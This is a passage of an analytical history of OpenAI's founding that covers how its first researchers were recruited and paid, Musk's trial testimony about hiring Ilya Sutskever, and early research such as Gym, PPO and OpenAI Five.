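The threat is harder to confirm. Altman was relaying secondhand information to a donor who feared DeepMind more than any other company, and the released emails contain no DeepMind counteroffer from after the launch. The only DeepMind figure Brockman recorded was an offer to John Schulman of $250,000 a year in total, which Schulman thought he could easily negotiate up to $300,000. The pay was good but hardly massive. OpenAI's original salary was $75,000 below the offer and its revised salary was $25,000 above it, before counting any YC stock, so Schulman may have given up very little money.

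Wojciech Zaremba gave up much more. Brockman noted that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered him about $1.25 million a year, though without "a concrete letter". Zaremba told Metz that the offers he turned down were "borderline crazy", at two to three times his market value. If he meant the same sum, he thought he was worth between about $400,000 and $600,000 a year. He also said that the size of the offers put him off, because the companies seemed to be paying at least partly to prevent OpenAI from existing. Such an offer can backfire, because the candidate can see from it how seriously the incumbents take the newcomer. Zaremba's account and Brockman's note both indicate that he was offered unusually high pay. They are better evidence of a bidding war than Altman's message about DeepMind, although the large offer recorded in the emails came from Facebook.

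At 4.41 that afternoon Musk congratulated the new team by email. He addressed eight of the nine technical founders, but Zaremba's name is missing for no obvious reason. He told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that recruiting the best people was their most important consideration. He recommended looking closely at brilliant people who had not finished their degrees, because it was better to have them "before they achieve a breakthrough".

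### The nine technical founders

The founders other than Sutskever and Brockman had more varied backgrounds than OpenAI's post suggested. It described them only as "world-class research engineers and scientists".

| Founder | Training | Before OpenAI | Speciality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Doctorate, Toronto, under Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Deep networks for images and translation |
| Greg Brockman | Left Harvard and then MIT without a degree | Stripe | Software engineering |
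| Trevor Blackwell | Doctorate, Harvard | Y Combinator; the robot maker Anybots | Robotics |
| Vicki Cheung | Computer science, Carnegie Mellon | Software start-ups, including Duolingo | Computing infrastructure |
| Andrej Karpathy | Doctoral research, Stanford, under Fei-Fei Li | Stanford; internships at Google and DeepMind | Networks that connect images and language |
| Durk Kingma | Doctoral research, Amsterdam, under Max Welling | University of Amsterdam | Generative models, which produce new examples of their data |
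| John Schulman | Doctoral research, Berkeley, under Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error |
| Pamela Vagata | Software engineering | Facebook | Systems for data and AI |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Doctoral research, New York University, under Rob Fergus and Yann LeCun | Internships at Google and Facebook | Networks that learn to carry out programs |

Among the machine-learning researchers, only Sutskever left a permanent research post at a large company. Karpathy, Kingma, Schulman and Zaremba were at or near the end of their doctorates, so Musk's advice about people without finished degrees described much of the team he was writing to. Apart from Sutskever and Vagata, OpenAI mostly recruited people before Google, DeepMind and Facebook had hired them permanently, so it is a little misleading to say that it raided those companies. Competing this way was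 cheaper, because a doctoral student who accepted $175,000 was refusing larger offers but still getting a large raise on a student's stipend.

The five researchers came from five universities but had close connections. Sutskever had been Hinton's student in Toronto, where Karpathy had earned his first degree. Zaremba had studied under LeCun and Kingma under Welling, both of whom had worked with Hinton in Toronto early in their careers. Sutskever and Zaremba had already written papers together, and Kingma had worked with Jimmy Ba of Toronto to devise Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network's weights during training. LeCun also ran the AI lab at Facebook, which had offered Zaremba $1.25 million.

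The advisers extended this network. Abbeel was Schulman's supervisor. Sergey Levine had worked in Abbeel's group and had published with both of them that year on a more stable way to train simulated robots by trial and error. Bengio had helped with the list. All three were established academics whose names would reassure young researchers that joining an unusual new nonprofit would not end their scientific careers. There is less evidence that they did much day-to-day work for the lab in 2015. The other two advisers were Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, and Vishal Sikka, the chief executive of Infosys, which was also named as a donor.

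### What persuaded them

Most of those who explained their choice named the mission first. One Google employee told Metz he was willing to move to OpenAI partly for the colleagues but largely for the mission. On launch day, Altman told Musk that recruits were saying DeepMind's offers "unfortunately dont have 'do the right thing' on their side". His account may be less reliable because he was writing to a donor and was in charge of keeping the team together. Zaremba's refusal of Facebook's offer is harder to discount, because the offer was more than twice what OpenAI paid him after the raise, even with the YC stock counted at Brockman's full valuation.

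The chance to work with the other recruits probably mattered about as much. Brockman seems to have thought so, since he concentrated on getting candidates to meet before he sent out offer letters. This motive is hard to separate from the mission, because the mission helped attract good colleagues, who in turn made it more believable.

The freedom to publish explains less about why researchers joined OpenAI than the launch post implies. Google and Facebook already let their researchers publish a great deal, partly because they couldn't hire academics otherwise. OpenAI's promise was broader, since it also covered code and patents and the lab had no shareholders who might later object. A recruit might reasonably have valued these additions.

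Pay mattered more than the founders publicly suggested. Altman told Musk that the mission motivated everyone and, in the same message, proposed raising their salaries by more than half, to $275,000. He may have been right about both the mission and the raise. People who accept less money for a cause still notice whether their employer is exploiting their willingness to do so, and the new salary was enough that most of them could stop thinking about pay for a while.

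Musk guaranteed the $1 billion and was ready to telephone anyone who hesitated, but his involvement also worried at least one of the people the lab most wanted. In texts to Brockman that Lopatto quotes, Sutskever imagined Musk spending half a day a week with the team and feared that the work environment could become "very stressful". He thought it would be hard to stop because Musk would be "bankrolling it".

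Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who said yes, and much of it dates from when they were still at OpenAI and trying to hire others. Such people tend to remember the reasons that make their choice look good. It would help to hear from the tenth guest in Napa and from the potential early member who, according to Summify, went to Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Amodei and Olah had advised Brockman before the lab existed and were on the list for the first dinner, yet neither was on the staff in December. Their reasons for waiting would show more about how persuasive the offer was than another founder's account of the mission.

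## Ilya Sutskever's move from Google

Sutskever was the backers' most important recruit. He was OpenAI's only established machine-learning researcher, and without him the lab would have opened as a group of promising students backed by some famous businessmen.

He was also the recruit most likely to bring others. "When you hire a star, you are not just hiring a star," said Chris Nicholson, head of the AI start-up Skymind, in Metz's (2018) article on OpenAI's salaries, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. Nicholson meant that the employer also gets everyone the star attracts. Hiring him also had the advantage, for backers who feared Google, of taking him away from the company.

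Musk rated Sutskever very highly. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* quotes a 2017 email in which Musk called Karpathy arguably the second-best person in the world in computer vision "after Ilya". Musk later described hiring Sutskever as "one of the toughest recruiting battles I've ever had" and as the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success, according to Fortune (2023). By then he was claiming credit for the hire, so the private email is better evidence of his opinion.

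### AlexNet and sequence-to-sequence learning

The contest Hinton and his two students won in 2012 used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog, and tested them on new pictures. A program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered, missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

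AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer receives numbers from only a small patch of the image, and all the units that detect the same feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, share one set of weights. The network has to learn each feature only once, wherever it appears in a picture, and needs far fewer weights than if every unit were connected to every pixel. Later layers combine edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. Even so, AlexNet had about 60 million weights, a very large number at the time. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games.

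Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s. This one was new mainly in its size and the size of its data set, and Sutskever had been convinced that a large enough network would win. Hinton has since joked that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, and Hinton got the Nobel Prize. If that is right, Sutskever's main contribution was seeing which problem was worth attempting, a useful talent for a future laboratory director.

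At Google, Sutskever turned to language. A network like AlexNet has inputs and outputs of fixed size, which is awkward for translation because a French sentence seldom has exactly as many words as its English original. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published a solution called sequence-to-sequence learning, which uses two networks. The first reads the English sentence one word at a time and updates a list of 8,000 numbers after each word, so that the final list is a summary of the sentence. The second starts from this list and produces the French sentence one word at a time. Each new word becomes part of the input for the next, until the network produces an end-of-sentence marker. Both networks are trained together on millions of pairs of translated sentences, without a dictionary or rules of grammar.

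The three researchers found that the system translated much better when they fed in the English words in reverse order. This put the first English words just before the first French ones, which probably made them easier to link during training. On a standard English-to-French test, five such systems combined scored 34.8 on a scale that measures overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a conventional system. The margin was small, but the conventional method had years of engineering behind it. Google put a more elaborate version of the idea into its translation service in 2016. ChatGPT also produces its answers one small piece of text at a time, with each piece depending on those before it.

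### Google's offer and OpenAI's

Google tried to keep him. Sutskever testified on 11 May 2026 that it had offered him $6 million a year, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. That was nearly five times the sum Facebook had mentioned to Zaremba. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, gives the same figure but adds that the job was at DeepMind. Both reports can be right, because Google owned DeepMind. Sutskever had also already worked with DeepMind's researchers on AlphaGo, their program for the board game Go. If the blog is correct, Altman's launch-day warning about "massive counteroffers" from DeepMind was better founded than the emails alone suggest. Neither report dates the offer.

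Two older pieces of evidence fit Sutskever's testimony, though he was recalling a sum from more than ten years earlier and having refused so much money reflects well on him. In a February 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman worried about losing another recruit if Google started "throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". In 2018, years before the lawsuit, Sutskever said he had turned down offers for "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI".

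Metz found in OpenAI's tax filing that the lab paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. This is a little under a third of the $6 million a year Google offered, which fits "multiple times" well. But the $1.9 million included a signing bonus, which is normally paid only once, while Google's offer was for every year. If Sutskever earned the founding team's usual salary of $275,000, about $1.6 million of his pay was bonus. His salary may have been higher, because Brockman listed Sutskever, Blackwell and himself as "special cases". Unless OpenAI later gave Sutskever a large raise, Google's offer was probably more than three times his yearly pay at OpenAI after the first year.

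It was still an extraordinary amount for a small charity. OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016 and spent a little over $7 million on their pay and benefits, about a quarter of which went to Sutskever. The donors' money could not match Google's offer, but it is fairly clear that it let him give up much less than he would have under the standard offer letter. He could also afford to give up money more easily than most researchers, since he had been one of the three owners of DNNresearch when Google bought it.

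OpenAI also gave him a position that Google was unlikely to match. Just after turning 29, he became research director, in charge of all the lab's scientific work. Altman's plan of 20 November also gave him one of the first three board seats, so he and either of the other members could have outvoted the third, even Musk, who was about to guarantee the funding.

The launch announcement named Altman and Musk as co-chairs but did not mention a board seat for Sutskever. He joined the board later, and in 2023 he voted to remove Altman. He seems to have had authority from early on. *Achiam talked about the roles of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever* (2026) reports that Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, testified that the two men were the "main leaders" in the early days and that Sutskever was the "scientific visionary".

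### Who recruited him

Musk testified that he "came up with the idea, the name, recruited the key people" and provided all of the initial funding, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). His claim to the idea is doubtful, since the earliest proposal for the lab in the released emails is Altman's. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, quotes a more careful claim, that Musk was "instrumental in recruiting Ilya Sutskever and most of the initial team".

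Musk also told the jury that the hire had ended his friendship with Larry Page, one of Google's two founders. According to AIChief, the men had been so close that Page once told the interviewer Charlie Rose he would rather give his money to Musk than to a charity. By Musk's account, they first quarrelled about the dangers of AI. When he asked what would happen if it wiped out all humans, Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) covers this exchange, which Musk testified was the reason OpenAI exists. He said that Page and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, later tried repeatedly to keep Sutskever, and that once Sutskever had left, Page "refused to speak to me ever again".

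Musk is the only witness to most of this. He had told the story before, including to his biographer Walter Isaacson, but never under oath, and Page had made no public statement about it when AIChief covered the testimony. The story also suits Musk, since in it he loses a friend by defending humanity. Even if every detail is true, Page's anger is weak evidence of who did the recruiting. Musk was the founder who was friends with Page, so Page might have felt betrayed by him even if someone else had recruited Sutskever.

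The other three have been less specific. Under cross-examination by Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, Altman agreed that in 2015 Musk was "one of the most respected innovators in the country", while he himself had had only modest success in building a company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This makes it more plausible that Musk's reputation influenced recruits. Lopatto (2026) reported that Brockman's long account of the founding centred on Altman and Sutskever and involved Musk only tangentially. Brockman objected to that summary when Molo put it to him and pointed out that Musk's money had been key. Altman and Brockman were both defendants and had good reason to minimise Musk's role.

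The published accounts of Sutskever's hour on the stand don't include a statement about who recruited him, though he should be the best witness on that question. He did testify that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur early on, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). He also had reasons to favor either side, since he had fallen out with Altman and Brockman but still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion.

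The rival claims about who recruited Sutskever are easier to judge if the first contact, the months of persuasion and his final acceptance are considered separately. Altman most likely made the first contact, since he arranged the Menlo Park dinner. Brockman first met Sutskever at that dinner, so he can't have made the first contact. Musk may have suggested inviting Sutskever, but the released emails do not include an invitation.

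Brockman and Altman probably did most of the persuading. Sutskever texted Brockman about his fear that Musk would make the lab a stressful place to work. On 22 November Brockman told Musk that "Sam, Ilya, and I are thinking about new names" and asked for his input. WIRED describes Sutskever as joining shortly after Brockman, but by then he was already helping to plan the lab. Musk was not part of this daily work. His fame and his guarantee of $1 billion made the lab more credible, and if Google's founders were pressing Sutskever to stay, it must have helped to have someone of similar standing backing the lab. Fortune (2023) wrote that Musk persuaded him, but the texts suggest that Sutskever also had to be persuaded to work with Musk.

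On the day of OpenAI's launch, Musk still did not know whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join. He emailed Altman to ask, "Has Ilya come back with a solid yes?" Altman replied 75 minutes before the news was due out, "yes committed committed. just gave his word."

Since Musk had to ask, Sutskever presumably gave his word to Altman or to someone working with him. But Musk also wrote that if anyone seemed at all uncertain, he was "happy to call them personally too". The "too" may mean that he had already called Sutskever, or only that he would call people in addition to Altman raising their pay. He added that he had told Emma, apparently an assistant, that this was his "absolute top priority". The message is the best written support for his claim, and he wrote it long before there was a lawsuit.

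It is unclear whether a call from Musk changed Sutskever's mind. Sutskever's earliest message in the archive dates from 2 January 2016, three weeks after he accepted. The jury did not need to decide the question because, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, it found that Musk had sued too late. "Instrumental" therefore seems a fair word for Musk's part in the hire. Saying that Musk recruited Sutskever leaves out Altman, who probably brought Sutskever in and was the one who could report his answer, and Brockman, to whom Sutskever took his doubts.

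## Pay and hiring in 2016, and the case of Ian Goodfellow

On 21 February 2016, ten weeks after the launch, Brockman emailed OpenAI's co-chairs, Musk and Altman, about pay. OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the founding, and he did not yet feel comfortable deciding the terms alone. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which is the best record of the lab's pay policy in its first year. In it, Brockman set out what OpenAI was offering, what he had heard about its competitors' pay, and which candidates he feared losing.

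### Two pay scales

After the December raise, the founding team earned $275,000 a year and received 0.25 percent of YC stock. OpenAI offered new hires less, with a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take in cash or equivalent YC or SpaceX stock. The bonus depended on a performance review and could be nothing or far more than $125,000. Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and reward the strongest people through the bonus.

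At his valuation of the YC stock, a founder's package was worth about $535,000 a year and a new hire's about $300,000. Start-ups similarly give their first employees more shares. But a new recruit from Google had to weigh a known salary against a bonus that depended on the judgment of a lab with no record of paying one. Brockman told Musk they would "have to really sell people on the bonus multiplier".

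The SpaceX option was Musk's idea. In a November 2015 email that The Verge describes, he told Altman that he could "pretty much do what I want on the SpaceX side" because the company was private. But he complained the same month that YC stock muddied the staff's incentives. Shares in SpaceX, which Musk controlled, would have muddied them at least as much and tied the researchers to one of OpenAI's co-chairs.

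The founders could also switch permanently to the $125,000 bonus or its equivalent in either stock. Brockman did not know whether any of them had. Switching probably meant giving up their YC stock, which would have made it a poor deal, since he valued that stock at about twice the bonus.

### The value of the YC stock

Brockman's estimate that $125,000 of YC stock, or 0.12 percent, would be worth about $750,000 after eight years depends on his discount of 20 percent a year. After one year's reduction $750,000 becomes $600,000, after two it becomes $480,000, and after eight it is about $126,000. Starting from the bonus instead, the calculation is:

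$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000

The usual formula treats 20 percent as a yearly rate of return, so that each year's value is 1.2 times the last. It gives a much lower figure:

$125,000 × 1.2⁸ ≈ $537,000

The two results differ because taking 20 percent off a sum is the same as dividing it by 1.25, so Brockman's "20% annualized discount" was a 25 percent rate of return by the usual convention. This probably favoured employees who chose stock. If 0.12 percent was going to be worth $750,000, its 2016 value by the usual formula would have been about $174,000, and a $125,000 bonus would have bought only about 0.086 percent.

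The $750,000 was a guess. If the 0.12 percent referred to YC's holdings in a single year's start-ups, those holdings would have had to be worth about $625 million eight years later for the stock to reach that value. The calculation also assumes that staff could sell everything then, and that the discount was large enough to cover the risk of failure. Most start-ups return little, and an investor like YC depends on a few very large successes, so in a typical year the stock would probably have done worse than the average. It was still safer than shares in one start-up, because it was spread across many companies.

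### What the competitors paid

Brockman listed five "salary datapoints" in the email.

| Company | Researcher | Annual pay | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | John Schulman | $250,000 in total | An offer; Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000 |
| Facebook | Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million | A verbal offer, with no letter |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 | Current pay, much of it in stock he had yet to earn by staying |
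| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock | Current pay |
| Apple | Unnamed candidates | $550,000 in cash | Offers; Brockman presumed that stock came on top |

These are one recruiter's reports, and most of them probably came from the researchers, who had some reason to quote high numbers to a prospective employer. Brockman also had a reason to persuade Musk that competition was fierce. But the general level is credible. Two years later, Metz reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and that packages for the best-known specialists ran into the millions. OpenAI's standard offer to new hires was at the bottom of the $300,000 to $500,000 range.

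Pay alone did not decide where researchers worked. Apple was offering twice the founding team's salary in cash, but Brockman called the company "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting. Apple published very little of its AI research at the time, which may have put off people who cared about their scientific reputations.

OpenAI also paid interns below the market. It offered $9,000 a month, while Facebook offered the same with free housing and Google about $11,000 in total. Brockman thought interns cared much more about the experience than the money, but suspected that the lab had already lost one candidate over the difference.

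### Recruiting Ian Goodfellow

Brockman considered Goodfellow one of the two best scientists in the field who were not already at OpenAI. He called the other, Alex Graves, "a DeepMind loyalist". Goodfellow worked at Google Brain and had finished his doctorate in 2014 at the University of Montreal, where Bengio taught. *Ian Goodfellow*, a short biography from KIBM, a research institute at the University of California, San Diego, credits him with inventing generative adversarial networks.

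Such a system trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into pictures, and the other tries to tell these pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the second network to detect more fakes and the first to make fakes that the second misses, until the fakes are hard to tell from photographs. Goodfellow was also an early researcher on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network confidently label a panda as a gibbon.

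OpenAI offered Goodfellow the founding team's terms, although he would arrive after the launch. At Brockman's valuation of the YC stock, the offer was worth about 30 percent less than the $765,000 a year he earned at Google. His salary would rise by $110,000, but the YC stock might be locked up until 2024, while he could sell Google shares as soon as he had earned them. Goodfellow had told Brockman that money was not his main concern, but that he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area. The YC stock would not help much with that if he couldn't sell it for eight years.

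Brockman expected Google to fight to keep Goodfellow. He asked Musk whether to treat the offer as final or to "be willing to slide depending on what Google offers", and suggested signing bonuses might help persuade people. Musk replied shortly after midnight, "Let's go higher." He said he was willing to revisit existing employees' pay if necessary, and warned that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Twelve minutes later Brockman agreed, and said he would work out the specifics with Altman.

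Goodfellow joined in March. OpenAI paid him $808,243 that year, according to the tax return on ProPublica, and Metz reported that this included a signing bonus. If his annual salary was $275,000, he would have earned between $206,000 and $229,000 in nine or ten months, leaving roughly $580,000 to $600,000 for the bonus. That is close to the $600,000 of Google stock he was giving up each year. The released emails do not include his final offer, so the match could be a coincidence, but it looks as though OpenAI replaced a year of his stock with cash.

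Goodfellow took no pay cut in his first calendar year at OpenAI. Nine or ten months at Google would have paid him at most about $638,000. He may still have turned down a larger counteroffer, and without another bonus his pay would have fallen in the second year.

Goodfellow left at the end of February 2017, after 11 months, and went back to Google Brain. He said that he had enjoyed his time at OpenAI, but that his work on adversarial examples and differential privacy (ways to learn from data without exposing the individuals in it) had him collaborating mostly with people at Google. OpenAI had many researchers in reinforcement learning but few in his specialities, and he reportedly spent much of his time on video calls with his future colleagues.

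This explanation may be incomplete, since people who change jobs rarely criticise either employer in public, but it is specific and fits his later career. He moved from Google to Apple in 2019 and left in 2022 because of its policy on returning to the office, according to The Decoder's *Apple's office policy drives a leading AI researcher to Google's Deepmind*. The reasons he gave for leaving OpenAI and Apple both concerned how and with whom he worked. Musk's readiness to pay probably helped bring Goodfellow to OpenAI, but a high salary could not give him colleagues in his own subject. His stay did give the lab something lasting, the Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning, which he founded there in 2016.

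Brockman's other candidate was Tulloch, an engineer at Facebook. Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut, since the standard offer was worth $500,000 a year less than he was earning. Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough, adding that others had given up more. Musk's answer seems to have allowed a better offer, but there is no record that OpenAI made one. Tulloch stayed at Facebook, later renamed Meta, until 2023, according to Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit less than a year*.

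### What the 2016 tax return shows about pay

OpenAI's returns for its first two years list the following amounts for its best-paid researchers and engineers.

| Employee | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | Not listed |
| Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 |
| Vicki Cheung | $297,917 | Not listed |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 |
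| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 |
| Durk Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Not listed | $508,584 |
| Andrej Karpathy | Not listed | $424,231 |

These amounts support Brockman's email. Schulman received exactly the founding team's salary, and Cheung received exactly thirteen months of it. Brockman, whom the email lists as a special case, seems to have stayed on the original $175,000. Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had been an adviser to the lab, joined the staff only in June, so his $425,000 included a signing bonus.

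OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, including more than $7 million, or over 60 percent, on pay and benefits. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* concluded that anyone who wants top AI talent should set aside "the lion's share" of the budget for wages.

Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel together received $3.1 million, almost half of all wages. The other 49 employees shared the remaining $3.5 million, an average of about $72,000 each. This average understates their rate of pay because the form counts everyone who worked there at any time in the year, including people who arrived late or stayed only for a summer.

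Metz noted that OpenAI's figures might understate what the researchers could earn at companies that offered stock options. The figures may also understate what the researchers earned at OpenAI, because the return probably omits the founders' YC stock, which was formally a fee for advising YC.

Only some of OpenAI's first researchers gave up much pay for the mission, though people often describe them as idealists who came cheaply. Zaremba and Sutskever, for example, gave up a great deal, while Schulman gave up little or nothing and Goodfellow earned more in 2016 than he would have at his old rate. Even the standard salary for new hires would have been high at almost any other charity. The mission seems to have lowered the cost of hiring, but donors still had to fund very high pay. Pay for Sutskever and Goodfellow alone used up about a fifth of what donors gave that year.

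The discount also shrank quickly. Schulman's pay rose by 160 percent in 2017 and Kingma's more than tripled, though some of Kingma's increase may reflect a fuller year of work. Musk had said that revisiting existing pay would be fine, and OpenAI had evidently done so by 2017. Even so, two of the three best-paid people of 2016 had left by the end of 2017. Goodfellow went to Google, and Abbeel left to start a robotics company with two colleagues from the lab. Abbeel later returned as a part-time adviser.

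Wages fell as a share of spending, from 59 percent in 2016 to 51 percent in 2017 and 26 percent in 2018, as total spending rose to $51.5 million. In 2018 Sutskever and Brockman each received $175,000, the salary in the original offer letters.

### Researcher pay in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI could pay in its own shares by then because it had created a for-profit company. Among its 2016 employees, only Sutskever received more than this average, which excludes salaries. The lab's total spending on pay in 2016 was about five times the 2025 average.

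Pay rose far more for the most sought-after people. After leaving Meta, Tulloch co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Meta tried to hire him back. According to Calcalist, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over six years. That is up to $250 million a year, or about 300 times the Facebook pay that had made him hesitate to join OpenAI in 2016. He turned the offer down at first, and the terms he later accepted are not public. He resigned in September 2026, less than a year after returning. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new models and its assistant, Muse.

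## What the founding team chose to research

Brockman recalled for Tech Brew that the research plan from the Napa outing had three steps: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, and then gradually learn more complicated things. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well. In unsupervised learning, a network finds patterns in data that nobody has labelled. Neither field was close to solved in 2015, and the last step was vague, so the plan is mostly useful as a record of where the founders expected progress to come from. It also suited the people they were hiring, since Schulman's doctoral work was on reinforcement learning and Kingma's was on a kind of unsupervised learning.

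The lab published more specific goals in 2016. OpenAI wanted to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, to build an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language and ask about anything unclear, and to play a wide variety of games with a single agent. It hoped that these projects would also produce general learning algorithms. In the first few years, the lab made the most progress on games.

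### Gym and PPO

OpenAI's first widely used product was Gym, a free software collection of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, released in the spring of 2016. The tasks range from Atari games to simulated robots learning to walk. They all share one interface, in which the learning program sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward, so researchers could try one algorithm on many tasks without rewriting it. They could also post their results on a public scoreboard. Four founders (Brockman, Cheung, Schulman and Zaremba) were among the seven people who wrote *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the paper that describes it. Gym contained no new learning method, but it became the de facto standard for the field, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on the successor that other developers now maintain.

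In February 2016 Musk told the team to achieve something within six to nine months that would make leading researchers "sit up and take notice". Sutskever replied that the lab could manage "a conventionally significant result" in that time, simply because its people were very good, but that one that changed the field would take longer.

Schulman had brought a promising idea from Berkeley for making training more stable. Researchers call the network that chooses actions a policy, and in any situation it assigns each possible action a probability. The simplest way to train one is to let it act for a while, work out which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjust the weights to make those actions more likely. But each batch of experience comes from the policy as it was before the adjustments. Too many adjustments from one batch can change the policy so much that the batch is no longer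 a guide to how it behaves, and its performance can collapse. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) dealt with this by strictly limiting how far the policy could move in each update. Their method was reliable but complicated.

At OpenAI, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the strict limit with a simpler rule. For each action in the batch, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. The new method, PPO for short, adjusts the weights to make the average of this expression as large as possible:

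min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy chose an action 10 percent of the time and it turned out well. The expression grows as the new policy raises that probability, but only up to 12 percent. If the action turned out badly, cutting its probability below 8 percent brings no gain. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the full penalty still applies to a policy that has moved the wrong way.

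The researchers tested the rule on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because training failed badly on one task.

The case for PPO was weaker on 49 Atari games. It had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, a more complicated rival. But over the last 100 rounds of training, ACER won 28 games and PPO only 19. PPO learned quickly and was easy to program, which seems to have mattered more in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, quotes an OpenAI post that calls PPO the lab's default "because of its ease of use and good performance". In July 2017 Sutskever also told Musk, who worried a lot about DeepMind, that DeepMind had used an older version of the algorithm to teach simulated figures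 to do parkour.

### Dota 2

OpenAI's largest early project was a program to play Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Gabe Newell's company, Valve, owns the game. Newell donated to OpenAI, and by April 2018 he was the only member of its informal advisory board. Dota 2 is in some respects much harder for a computer than chess, because a player sees only part of the map and makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

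The program learned by self-play, in which copies of the same network play against each other. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that the players, whatever their skill, always face opponents of about their own strength, so there is always something to learn. He thought this let researchers get "something out of nothing", because a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy. The lab was then working on a smaller, one-against-one version of Dota, which he promised to solve within a month. It took about two months, and in August 2017 the program beat a leading professional on stage at the game's annual world championship.

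For the full game, OpenAI trained a network with about 159 million weights and used five copies, one for each player on the team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training. The network played 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. It received a reward for winning and smaller rewards for useful steps, such as collecting resources, which the researchers chose using their knowledge of the game. OpenAI used PPO to adjust the network's weights. Training ran for ten months and used up to 1,536 graphics processors (GPUs) at a time.

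In April 2019 the system, called OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, including 3,140 in which the humans gave up. Without those, it won 99.0 percent. The restrictions matter more, because players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules made some of the program's decisions, such as the order in which it bought equipment.

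OpenAI Five was evidence that existing methods could achieve a lot at a large enough scale, and people inside OpenAI saw it that way. In April 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to the lab who kept Musk informed, told him that the sharp improvement had staff worried that AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. The project used Schulman's algorithm, but he is not one of its 25 listed authors. The only founders who are listed are Brockman, Cheung and Sutskever. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who both joined after the launch, set the project's research direction.

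### The robot hand

Abbeel and Zaremba wanted to apply the same kind of learning to physical robots. Trial and error on a robot is slow and can break it, so OpenAI trained its networks in simulation. But no simulation reproduces friction, weight and the looseness in a robot's joints exactly, so a policy that works in simulation often fails on the real robot.

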